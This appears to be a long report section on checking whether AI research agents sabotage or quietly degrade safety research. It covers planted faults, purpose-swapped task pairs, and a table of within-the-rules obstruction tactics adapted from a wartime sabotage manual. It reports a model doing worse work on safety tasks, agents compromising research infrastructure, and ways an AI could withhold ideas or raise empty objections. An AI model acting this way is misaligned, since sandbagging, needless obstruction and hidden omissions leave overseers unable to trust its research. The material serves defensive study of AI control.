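Miao and colleagues gave AI analysts opposing beliefs and measured how much their conclusions differed. A company can test its own workflow the same way, by telling some agents that the training method probably works and others that it probably does not. Half of each group analyses the summaries freely, and the other half has to follow the locked plan.

Suppose the free agents who believe in the method report an average benefit of 9 percentage points, and the free sceptics report 2. Under the plan, the two sides report 6.2 and 5.4, so the restrictions reduced the gap from 7 points to 0.8. With 20 agents on each side and a standard deviation of 2 points within each side, the standard error of the gap is 2 × √(2/20), or about 0.6 points, so the true gap under the plan could still be as large as 2 points.

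Each agent in the original experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, all 80 runs would cost about $134 if the summaries already exist.

The agents need as many rounds of analysis as the real AI researcher will get, because the opposing agents in the original experiment had almost the same results at first and diverged later. The company should compare the two sides' conclusions as well as their estimates. On the immigration question, a modest gap in the estimates went with a gap of 5.7 in the Z-statistics, more than the distance between a significant negative result and a significant positive one. If the company shuffles the labels of the two copies, the true benefit is zero, so any consistent gap between the two sides must come from their choices.

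A belief is a fairly mild motive, so the company should also test a group of agents told to report the largest benefit they can without breaking a rule. The company calculated earlier that the menus and free choices could move the result by at most 1.75 points. If these agents report benefits 3 points higher than neutral agents do, the company has overlooked a choice or misjudged how the choices combine.

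The logs may show which choices the rules still leave open to the AI. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the work of Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts did not fit a list of choices drawn up in advance. A company that checked only the choices on its own list could miss a similar share.

A small gap shows only that these agents did not manage to shift the result much. A more capable model might shift it more, so the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

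### Change only the stated purpose

An AI with no preferred answer may still do worse work for some purposes than for others, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. To check for this, the company can write pairs of tasks, like OpenAI's, that differ only in their stated purpose. For example, it could ask one worker to classify crashed runs for a study of truthful reporting by AI, and another to classify the same runs for a study of wasted computing time.

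Detecting a small gap takes many graded items. If the AI completes 16 percent of the items for one purpose and 10 percent for the other, as Astra did, the company needs about 490 items per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If the rates are 16 and 14 percent, it needs about 5,000 per version. Both figures assume that the items are independent, but items from the same task usually are not, so the company needs more than these figures suggest. The test is therefore most practical for short subtasks that a program can grade.

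Most workers in the restricted workflow never learn what the study is for. To check whether this protects the work, the company should add a third version that states no purpose. If the AI does as badly on this version as on the truthful-reporting one, it may have guessed the purpose from the data.

An AI that held back equally on every task would show no gap, and neither would one that recognised the pairs as a test. The company can partly check for the first problem by giving the same tasks to the model's predecessor and to a model from another developer. It should count open refusals separately.

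### Plant faults and see how many the reviewers find

The company also needs to know how good its reviewers are. It can put known faults into a copy of the study, send the copy through the normal checks, and use the share that reviewers find to estimate how many real faults they missed. Software engineers call this fault seeding. The estimate is

total real faults = real faults found × (planted faults ÷ planted faults found).

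If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, they have found 60 percent. If they also find 9 faults that nobody planted, the study probably had 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real faults, 6 of which they have not found.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter on software, compares this to counting fish. Biologists tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. If anglers then catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, the lake had about 6,000 untagged chub. But the same tags give no reliable estimate of the number of trout, because trout may be harder to catch.

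Real faults may likewise be harder to find than planted ones, especially if a saboteur chose them to get past the reviewers. The estimate is then too low:

| Share of real faults that reviewers find | Estimated real faults | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same as for planted faults | 15 | 6 |
| 45% | 20 | 11 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 15% | 60 | 51 |

A rate of 30 percent is realistic. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.58 and 3 of the nine errors. The company's reviewers may do better because they have logs and other artifacts, but whoever put the errors in the medical papers was not trying to hide them from those particular reviewers.

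Chance adds more uncertainty because only 20 faults were planted. A measured detection rate of 60 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 39 to 78 percent. Even if real faults are no better hidden than planted ones, between 3 and 14 real faults could remain undetected.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* directly tests the method's assumptions. The researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions with one planted error each. Overall, planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find. This is encouraging for honest mistakes but provides little evidence about sabotage. Errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

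The company should therefore plant faults of different difficulty and calculate a separate estimate for each level. Suppose reviewers found 9 of 10 obvious planted faults and 3 of 10 subtle ones. If they also found 3 obvious real faults and 6 subtle ones, the estimate is 3/0.9 + 6/0.3, or about 23 real faults, of which about 14 remain hidden. A single estimate based on all 20 planted faults would be 9/0.6, or 15 real faults, with only 6 still hidden.

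To get subtle faults, the company can ask an AI to change the study's result in ways these reviewers will miss. Each fault has to be large enough to matter but small enough to pass for ordinary work. The company should keep a sealed list of the faults and never use the altered copy for anything else, because *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* repeats a standard warning that engineers may forget to remove planted faults.

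Automatic checks need a right answer obtained independently of the work being checked. In an example from *Fault-Based Testing*, one test failed to expose a deliberate change to a program because the original program already gave the same wrong output. One of the chapter's authors used that program regularly and had believed it was correct.

Two reviewers working separately can provide a second estimate. If each finds 6 real faults and the reviewers have 3 in common, the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 3 = 12. This method needs no planted faults, but its estimate is also too low when some faults are easy for both reviewers to find and others are hard for both. If the two methods disagree, the company should plan for the higher number.

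### Obstruction that breaks no rule

All these tests check for bad work, but an AI can also slow a study down or make it less useful while every piece of its work passes inspection. It can do the minimum each acceptance test requires, work slowly, raise needless objections or withhold useful ideas.

Human workers have long used such tactics. In a work-to-rule strike, employees do only what their contracts require and follow even the time-consuming rules they would normally skip. Output falls, but the employer can hardly punish people for obeying its own rules. The tactic works because written rules rarely fit every situation, so a workplace also depends on its employees' judgement.

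The Office of Strategic Services, a US intelligence agency during the Second World War, recommended similar methods to people under enemy occupation. Its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944) covers slashing tyres and blocking pipes, but also sabotage that needs no tools, only poor decisions and a lack of cooperation. The manual advises saboteurs to find out which mistakes are normal in their jobs and then enlarge that "margin for error".

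Much of the advice is to insist on procedure. Managers should have three people approve what one could approve, and "apply all regulations to the last letter". Several items have close equivalents in the truthful-reporting study:

| Advice in the manual | What an AI researcher could do | How the company could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everything to large committees | Ask a person to approve every choice from a menu | Use the default until someone answers |
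| Haggle over precise wording | Dispute what "misleading" means for each borderline summary | Settle each question once for all later cases |
| Reopen earlier decisions | Keep proposing deviations from the plan | Require new evidence |
| Demand perfect work on unimportant products | Repeat a harmless step until every digit matches | Limit the time and computing for each subtask |
| Never pass on skill or experience | Notice that the judge misreads one type of log, and leave this out of the handoff | Plant such problems and see whether the AI reports them |

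The restrictions in earlier sections make some sabotage within the rules easier, because every approval, acceptance test and demand for evidence gives an AI another procedure to insist on. A company should therefore drop any rule that does not limit a choice that matters. This also gives honest workers fewer procedures to follow.

The company can have a person or another model judge whether each objection had substance, then use the matched tasks to see whether the AI raises more empty objections when the work is for safety research. Limiting the number of objections would be a mistake, because some of them will be right.

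Motive is hard to establish here too. The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* suggests over-caution as a cover for sabotage, and over-caution is also the most likely innocent explanation for Astra's behaviour. The company can respond to the delay without deciding whether it was sabotage. If another model does the same subtask equally well in a third of the time, the company should use that model instead.

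Planted observations, the last response in the table, extend fault seeding to things that no rule requires an AI to mention. For example, the company could add the same logging error to 20 records, where a careful reader would notice it but no subtask involves checking for it. If one model mentions the error in 15 cases and another in 4, the second model is either less observant or less forthcoming, both of which are undesirable in a researcher.

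### Work that consists of judgement

Some research tasks consist almost entirely of judgement, such as choosing a question, proposing an idea or building a conceptual argument. The earlier methods help little with these tasks. The company can't put the best idea on a menu unless it has already thought of it. People can preregister a test of an idea only after someone has proposed it, and an AI that withholds an idea produces no artifact to inspect.

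Suppose the company asks the AI to propose ten studies to follow the one on truthful reporting. All ten are sensible, and a panel of experts ranks them carefully. But the AI has left out the most important study, which would test whether the trained model also reports truthfully when it does safety research. The panel can judge the ten proposals without noticing what is missing. Similarly, people who could verify every insight the AI offered would still not know how many it had withheld.

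Tighter rules would defeat the purpose of asking the AI for new ideas, because the company cannot specify in advance what those ideas should be.

### Is enough safety research checkable?

How much this matters depends on how much safety research is of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research according to how people evaluate it:

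- In "number go up" research, people check whether a clear measure has improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.
- In "normal science", they check a claim against experiments or with mathematics. An example is the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in other ways.
- In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue about it. Examples include identifying new threats, clarifying what an agent is and planning an overall safety strategy.

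Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be checked, regardless of how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Work can also change category. Deceptive AI and methods of supervising it were once purely theoretical subjects, but researchers have begun to run experiments on them.

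#### The case that enough is checkable

Carlsmith thinks that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research. But he argues that people don't need to do it all themselves, because they could first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that building one takes no major conceptual advance, only much more of the experimental work researchers already do. He compares it to building an AI that can do physics, which does not require its builders to do much physics.

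This experimental work is unusually easy to check. Researchers can observe and alter an AI model far more freely than biologists can with a living brain, and they can often repeat an experiment quickly and cheaply. They could then use AI to run many experiments on evaluation itself, such as testing which forms of debate help people judge arguments in unfamiliar fields. The methods that worked better would later help them evaluate conceptual work.

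Carlsmith even thinks people might get useful work of this kind from an AI with hidden aims, if they could check the results rigorously and stop the AI from holding back. He considers this dangerous and would prefer to avoid it.

#### The case that the uncheckable part decides the outcome

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI research agents could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if none of them attempted sabotage. They are concerned about "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

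One fuzzy task is deciding what to measure. A company cannot test an advanced AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so it has to study substitutes, such as honesty in safer settings, and someone has to judge whether those substitutes are good enough. Another is steering a whole body of research by deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Poor judgement on either task could lead to a wrong assessment even if every experiment is sound.

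Even ordinary experiments depend on conceptual work. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *can we safely automate alignment research* describes looking up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and finding very different numbers. A reader has to work out what each number measures before using any of them. Carlsmith's essay partly anticipates this objection. He accepts that all experiments need interpretation, but points out that rival interpretations often lead to different predictions that researchers can test.

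That reply works well for a question like the one about neurotransmitters, but less well for the final decision to release a model, where the decisive test may be whether a disaster follows. Carlsmith admits that combining the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual work. He also notes that science's good record of evaluating its own results comes from fields where deliberate sabotage was rare.

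The two sides disagree more about who can do the uncheckable work than about whether it is necessary. If people can make these judgements themselves, a company can restrict its AI to checkable research and still benefit greatly. If there are too many judgements for people to make in time, the AI will make some of them, and the restrictions will not cover the most important part of the work. People can probably make the main judgement in the truthful-reporting study, which is whether honesty about coding is enough evidence of honesty elsewhere. It would be much harder for people to make all the judgements in an assessment that draws on thousands of such studies.

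### Partial remedies

A company can make it harder for an AI to withhold ideas by asking several models for proposals. If each of three models would leave out a particular good idea half the time, and they did so independently, all three would leave it out only one time in eight. But models from different companies share many errors, and may share blind spots and aversions too, so this method is most useful against a quirk of one model. The company can also compare the proposals, and if two models keep suggesting a kind of study that the third never mentions, it should investigate why.

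People can also make the final selection, which stops an AI from setting the research agenda directly. But they cannot select an idea that nobody proposed, and Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. The AI can still influence their choice through how it describes each option. People should therefore write down their own ideas before they read the AI's, and a second model should argue for each proposal. The company could also spend a tenth of its budget on proposals the AI ranked low. If these do as well as the ones it ranked high, its rankings are of little use, but finding out may take months.

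Comparing the AI's work with known strong answers gives quicker evidence. Carlsmith suggests using results that are not in the model's training data, either because they are too recent or because developers held them back. In his example, physicists who do not know string theory use an AI to try to reproduce recent results in the field. Forecasts can be checked against events that happened after the training data ends. Philosophy has fewer agreed answers, but researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI helps people find them.

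The company already knows that a model could improve its score in the truthful-reporting study by running fewer tests. To see whether the AI finds this loophole, the company can give it the original plan, without the hint, and ask how a worthless method might appear to succeed. If other models find the loophole and the AI does not, the company should not rely on the AI to criticise plans.

A good answer is weaker evidence, because an AI with a hidden aim might recognise the test and hold back only on questions nobody has answered yet. The company could make the test harder to recognise by mixing answered and open questions in the same format. It would still learn the most about the answered questions, although it wants the AI's ideas mainly on the open ones.

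## Weigh the usefulness lost against the harm prevented

A workflow can pass all these tests and still be a bad bargain, because restrictions make research slower, more expensive and sometimes worse. In the truthful-reporting study, the costs are these:

| Cost | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| Lower quality | A worker that sees only part of the study misses something that a worker with the whole picture would notice |
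| Lost exploration | The locked plan stops the AI from following up a surprising result |
| Extra computation | Several models judge the same summaries, and engineers replay parts of the training |
| Human checking time | People write the plan, read the exclusions and check samples of the verdicts |
| Delay | Finished work waits for someone to approve it |

A company should estimate these costs separately because it can often trade one for another. For example, having a second model judge the summaries uses more computation but saves staff time. The costs are also changing at different speeds.

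### Which tasks suffer when agents divide them

In early experiments, dividing a task made a model's answers less accurate. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* measured both accuracy and faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Answering each subquestion in a new context gave the most faithful reasoning and the least accurate answers. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave the least faithful reasoning and the most accurate answers, and writing all the subquestions and answers in one pass fell in between on both measures. The experiment covered four question-answering tasks and one model from 2023, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size today.

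Making work easy to check can also reduce accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a "helpful" version of a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could verify, and a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful version's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky version's. Training for correct answers alone produced a more accurate model, but its solutions were harder to follow.

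The most detailed recent comparison shows that the effect of dividing work depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with one agent working alone or several working as a team. They gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step simply joined their outputs. In another, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked it before combining it. The table shows how each team's success rate compared with that of a single agent:

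| Task | Separate agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −50% |

In software engineering, every kind of team did between 2 and 15 percent worse than a single agent.

Financial analysis gained most because its parts could be done at the same time. A single agent had to go through news and company filings one after another and ran out of room to analyze them in depth, while a team could examine several sources at once. Planning lost most because each step depended on the last. To craft an item in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent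 could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about three simple steps.

The coordinator's checks helped on four of the five tasks in the table. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in coordinated teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the share of tasks that failed, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

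This evidence suggests that the truthful-reporting study would lose little from splitting up the 4,000 summaries, since each can be judged on its own. Debugging a failed training run is more like the planning game because each test depends on what the last one revealed. One worker should therefore keep the whole job, and the company should check what that worker hands over.

The comparison by Kim and colleagues is only a rough guide to restricted workflows, because it varied how agents worked together rather than comparing a fixed workflow with a free agent. Its matched budgets also put teams at a disadvantage that a company could avoid by spending more. The two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks per arrangement, so small differences there may be noise. The statistical model explained about 37 percent of the variation in performance, so a company would still have a lot to learn about its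 own tasks. The test with opposed beliefs already includes free and restricted runs of the same study, so the company can make its own comparison for little extra money by recording each run's accuracy, cost, staff hours and elapsed days.

### How much exploration is there to lose

A locked plan loses more usefulness if the AI would have found something better along the way. Successful research usually involves many failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, and two leading contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A workflow that allowed only one approach, chosen in advance, would have produced very little.

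But AI agents are still much weaker at this kind of search than at well-defined tasks. METR let six models work on the contest, with up to $10,000 per model for each run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle but that many were not very original. However, the agents started from a program people had already optimised heavily, and newer models may do better.

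Other tests support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on a test that gave leading agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of credit to investigate them. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

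Companies do not yet seem to rely on AI for many of these decisions. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output of the company's coding agents. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company that reserved those decisions for people would therefore lose little of what it now gets from AI. It would lose more by forbidding exploration within a study, such as trying several explanations for a crash. The 500 tasks set aside for exploration preserve some of that benefit.

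### Computation is getting cheaper

Running a check twice costs money, but the price is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year across mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model could score 75 percent on an exam of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If judging a summary cost the same as answering one of these questions, judging all 4,000 would have cost $1,200 at the earlier price and $1.60 at the later one, so the company could then afford three judges for every summary.

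Roodman and Bye find that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of any given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A company can rely on prices continuing to fall but should not budget on an exact rate.

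Companies may spend more on AI even as prices fall, because people use more of it as it improves. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents was worth a little over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By October it was $2,400, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Companies that keep using models of the same ability do save money, and those models are often good enough for checking. Judging a summary against a list of failures is much easier than designing the study, so an older model can do it. The fall in price is for running models, so it doesn't show that training a second copy of one has become cheaper.

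### Human checking time

Staff time doesn't get cheaper the way computation does. Suppose a study's checks cost $1,000 in computation and $1,000 in staff time. If computation becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $2,000 to $1,077, and making computation even cheaper can save at most another $77. A reader made a similar point in a comment under Roodman and Bye's article. The price of finished work includes retries, verification and a person's approval, so it probably falls much more slowly than the price of reaching a benchmark score.

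Direct measurements of review time are scarce, and the closest evidence is OpenAI's records of which tasks needed help. In the six months before its September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI counted only interventions, so the figure does not show how long people spent. By October, agents were completing 35 percent of such tasks alone, up from 13 percent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23 to 46 percent.

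TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people much effort to correct. Unrestricted work therefore also needs human attention, and only the additional time that restrictions require counts against them. A workflow that finds such mistakes early might even save time overall.

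How much help agents need also depends on the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them and 25 percent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Where agents usually need help, someone is already looking closely at the work, so adding a formal check may sacrifice little usefulness.

Reviewing everything is still impractical for a large research group. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. If each hour of agent work took a person six minutes to review, staff would spend about two and a half hours of every eight-hour day on review.

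Good artifacts reduce this burden. In the example record from the truthful-reporting study, the judges called 1,018 summaries misleading and quoted a sentence to support each verdict. If a person needs a minute to compare each quote with the log, checking all of them takes 17 hours. The 2,892 "truthful" verdicts come with no such evidence. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 241 hours, or about six working weeks, while checking a random sample of 200 would take 17 hours. The company can check every "misleading" verdict and a sample of the "truthful" ones, and have a different model check the rest.

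### Delay

Approvals can take longer than the work. If each of the study's eight subtasks waits half a day for approval, the study takes four extra days, even if the AI needs only one day to do the work. The company can shorten the delay by letting scripts approve routine outputs and by running independent subtasks at the same time. It could also let later steps start before earlier ones are approved, as long as it discards their results if an earlier step fails its check and nobody sees the study's result before the plan allows.

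OpenAI had to restrict its research abruptly in the summer of 2026, which gives some idea of how restrictions affect the rest of a company's work. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

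In the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI thinks this indicates that researchers moved some of their work to models without the new restrictions. These restrictions were security measures rather than limits on research choices, and computing power is not the same as progress. But the episode suggests that a company can keep most of its hardware busy while it restricts one model. It also shows that restrictions should apply to the study instead of the model, because a researcher could otherwise avoid them by switching to another model, whose work may need just as much checking.

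### Longer tasks change the best way to split work

Short subtasks waste more ability as models become able to work alone for longer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America, time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, or grew eightfold a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and were becoming harder to measure. If one agent could do a 25-hour task alone, a company that cut the task into half-hour pieces would have to specify and check 50 of them.

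Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already succeed on more than about 45 percent of a set of tasks, because there was less room to improve and the coordination overhead stayed the same. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more sets of tasks.

However, a 50 percent success rate is too low for work that a safety decision depends on, and benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates, adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, a leading model had reached four hours at the same success rate in early 2026.

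These estimates weaken the claim that short subtasks waste much of an AI's ability. But they probably exaggerate how badly an AI would do in a restricted workflow, because everyday requests are often vague, while each subtask in the truthful-reporting study has stated inputs, outputs and an acceptance test. Good specifications may therefore recover some of the quality lost by splitting up the work.

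Half an hour seems a sensible starting length for each piece of work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Cutting a five-hour task into half-hour pieces could therefore make the AI much more reliable on each piece, but cutting those into three-minute pieces would add handoffs for little gain. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares different tasks rather than parts of the same task. The company can use shorter pieces where it needs a particular output to check, such as the list of failures in each run, or where it wants to limit how much one worker can affect.

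Together with falling prices, this favours a gradual change in method. Very fine divisions are becoming more wasteful, while duplicate runs and automatic checks are becoming cheaper. A company might let one agent do a longer piece of work, have a different model repeat it, and use its scarce human time to review the disagreements. The million-step experiment shows that tiny steps and repeated votes can work over a very long task when every step has one right answer, but duplicates do not protect against errors or aims that the models share. The company should also keep the most influential choices out of the longer pieces, because they would otherwise give the AI more discretion.

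### A break-even calculation

A company can compare the costs of restriction with the harm it prevents by putting them all in the same units. Suppose that a study done without restrictions is worth 100 if the AI works honestly, and that sabotage would cost 400. With restrictions, the study is worth only 70 and checking costs 10, but sabotage costs 80 because the AI can do less damage. If p is the chance of sabotage, the expected values are:

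free work: 100 − 400p

restricted work: 70 − 10 − 80p = 60 − 80p

The two are equal when 40 = 320p, so restriction pays if the chance of sabotage is above 12.5 percent. In general, the threshold is

(usefulness lost + cost of checking) ÷ (reduction in the cost of sabotage).

If the company improves the workflow so that restricted work is worth 90 and checking costs 5, the threshold becomes 15/320, or about 4.7 percent.

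| Chance of sabotage | Free work | Restricted work | Improved restricted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 59 | 84 |
| 5% | 80 | 56 | 81 |
| 12.5% | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 30% | −20 | 36 | 61 |

Above 25 percent, unrestricted work has a negative expected value, so the company would do better to cancel the study than to run it that way.

The other numbers are as uncertain as the chance of sabotage, and some matter much more than others:

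| Change to the original example | Restriction pays above |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.5% |
| Restrictions remove all the harm from sabotage | 10% |
| Restrictions remove only half the harm | 20% |
| Delay costs another 20 | 18.8% |
| Restrictions also prevent honest errors that would cost 20 | 6.3% |
| Sabotage costs ten times as much, with or without restrictions | 1.3% |

Making the restrictions perfect lowers the threshold only from 12.5 to 10 percent, while reducing how much usefulness they sacrifice lowers it to 4.7 percent. Perfecting them would be better only if the chance of sabotage were above about 31 percent. A designer who has already removed most of the room for sabotage should therefore look next for approvals, handoffs and rules that make the AI much less useful without preventing much harm.

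#### Choosing the inputs

The usefulness lost to restrictions is the easiest to estimate, since the company can measure it in trial runs. The harm from sabotage depends on the decision the study informs. A wrong answer about the colour of a chart might do no harm, but one about whether a training method makes the next model truthful could affect everything that model does.

Nobody can measure the chance of sabotage with any confidence. The company should also count poor work of the kind OpenAI found in Astra, since it does the same harm whatever the cause. The chance used in this calculation is therefore higher than the chance of deliberate sabotage.

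If the company cannot decide between two estimates of the chance of sabotage, it can average them. If it finds 1 percent and 30 percent equally plausible, the average is 15.5 percent. That is above the original threshold, so the company should restrict the work, even though the restriction may well prove unnecessary. A simple average is too optimistic if the models most likely to commit sabotage are also the most skilled at it, because the harm would then be greatest in the cases where sabotage is likely.

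The calculation also treats each study separately, but a model that works on a hundred studies and has a hidden aim may harm all of them. The average loss per study is the same, but the company faces a small chance of a very large loss instead of occasional small ones. A company that could not recover from such a loss should restrict the work at a lower threshold.

#### The benefit of catching honest errors

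Most errors that the checks find will probably be honest mistakes. In METR's speed contest, for example, careful verification showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. A company that had accepted those results would have wasted time building on them.

The formula can include this benefit. Suppose honest errors reduce the value of free work by 30 on average and of restricted work by 10. The restrictions then recover 20 of the 40 in value that they remove, and the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.3 percent. If they recovered all 40, they would cause no net loss even if the AI never committed sabotage.

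The company should therefore estimate this benefit before it argues about the chance of sabotage, by counting honest errors in past studies and finding out which checks would have caught them. Staff who doubt that their AI would sabotage anything may still accept a check that recently saved them a week of work. But some restrictions have little value of this kind. Hiding a study's purpose from a worker does not help with careless arithmetic mistakes, so the case for it depends more on preventing bias and sabotage.

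### Will companies keep restrictions that slow them down?

Even if restrictions prevent enough harm to justify the lost usefulness, a company may drop them once a competitor works faster without them. This pressure grows as unrestricted AI becomes more useful. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

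The effect on a whole company is harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increases in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Even if AI accounts for only part of the acceleration, a company that gave up much of that advantage would expect to fall behind.

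One reply is that a company can reserve the full workflow for studies that inform safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, adopt a training method or relax a safeguard. Suppose it runs 1,000 studies a year, each worth 100, and 50 of them inform such decisions. In the original example, restricting a study reduces its value by 40, before counting any harm prevented. Restricting all 1,000 would lose 40 percent of the total value, but restricting only those 50 would lose 2 percent. With the improved workflow, the loss would be less than 1 percent, too small to make most companies lose a race.

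This reply answers the concern about lost usefulness well, but the company has to prevent people from moving studies out of the restricted group. A team in a hurry could call its work exploratory and then cite it in a release decision. The company can require that safety decisions rely only on studies that followed the restricted workflow from the start. If an unrestricted study finds something important, someone has to repeat it under the restricted workflow before anyone acts on the result. Teams then have a reason to choose the restricted workflow early, because doing the study twice takes longer.

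Unrestricted work can also affect the restricted studies. An AI working freely might write the library that runs the evaluations or prepare the data that trains the judge. The company therefore has to check whatever these studies depend on, so the restricted group is larger than the list of studies. If it covers the equivalent of 150 studies instead of 50, the usefulness lost rises from 2 to 6 percent.

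If only safety work is restricted, safety may fall further behind, because research on making models more capable can proceed freely while safety research waits for approvals. This is a reason to choose which studies to restrict based on the decisions they inform, not their subject. Early safety research can then be as free as any other research, while a study that measures a model's dangerous abilities should be restricted even if a capabilities team runs it.

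Pressure to drop restrictions may also reflect a difference between the company's interests and everyone else's. Suppose that sabotage of a study would do 400 units of harm to the company and 4,000 to society as a whole, and that restrictions would prevent four fifths of each. Restricting the study is then in the company's interest if the chance of sabotage is above 12.5 percent, and in society's interest if it is above 1.3 percent. Between those figures, a company that correctly calculates its own interest will still restrict too little. Competition makes this worse because it makes delay more harmful to the company.

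Rules that apply to all competitors would reduce both problems, since nobody would fall behind by following them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). A rule limited to decisive safety studies would be easier to accept than one covering all research. An outside inspector could compare the locked plans, logs and artifacts with the decision they supported. The inspector would still need access to the company's records, and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much evidence a company may want to keep private.
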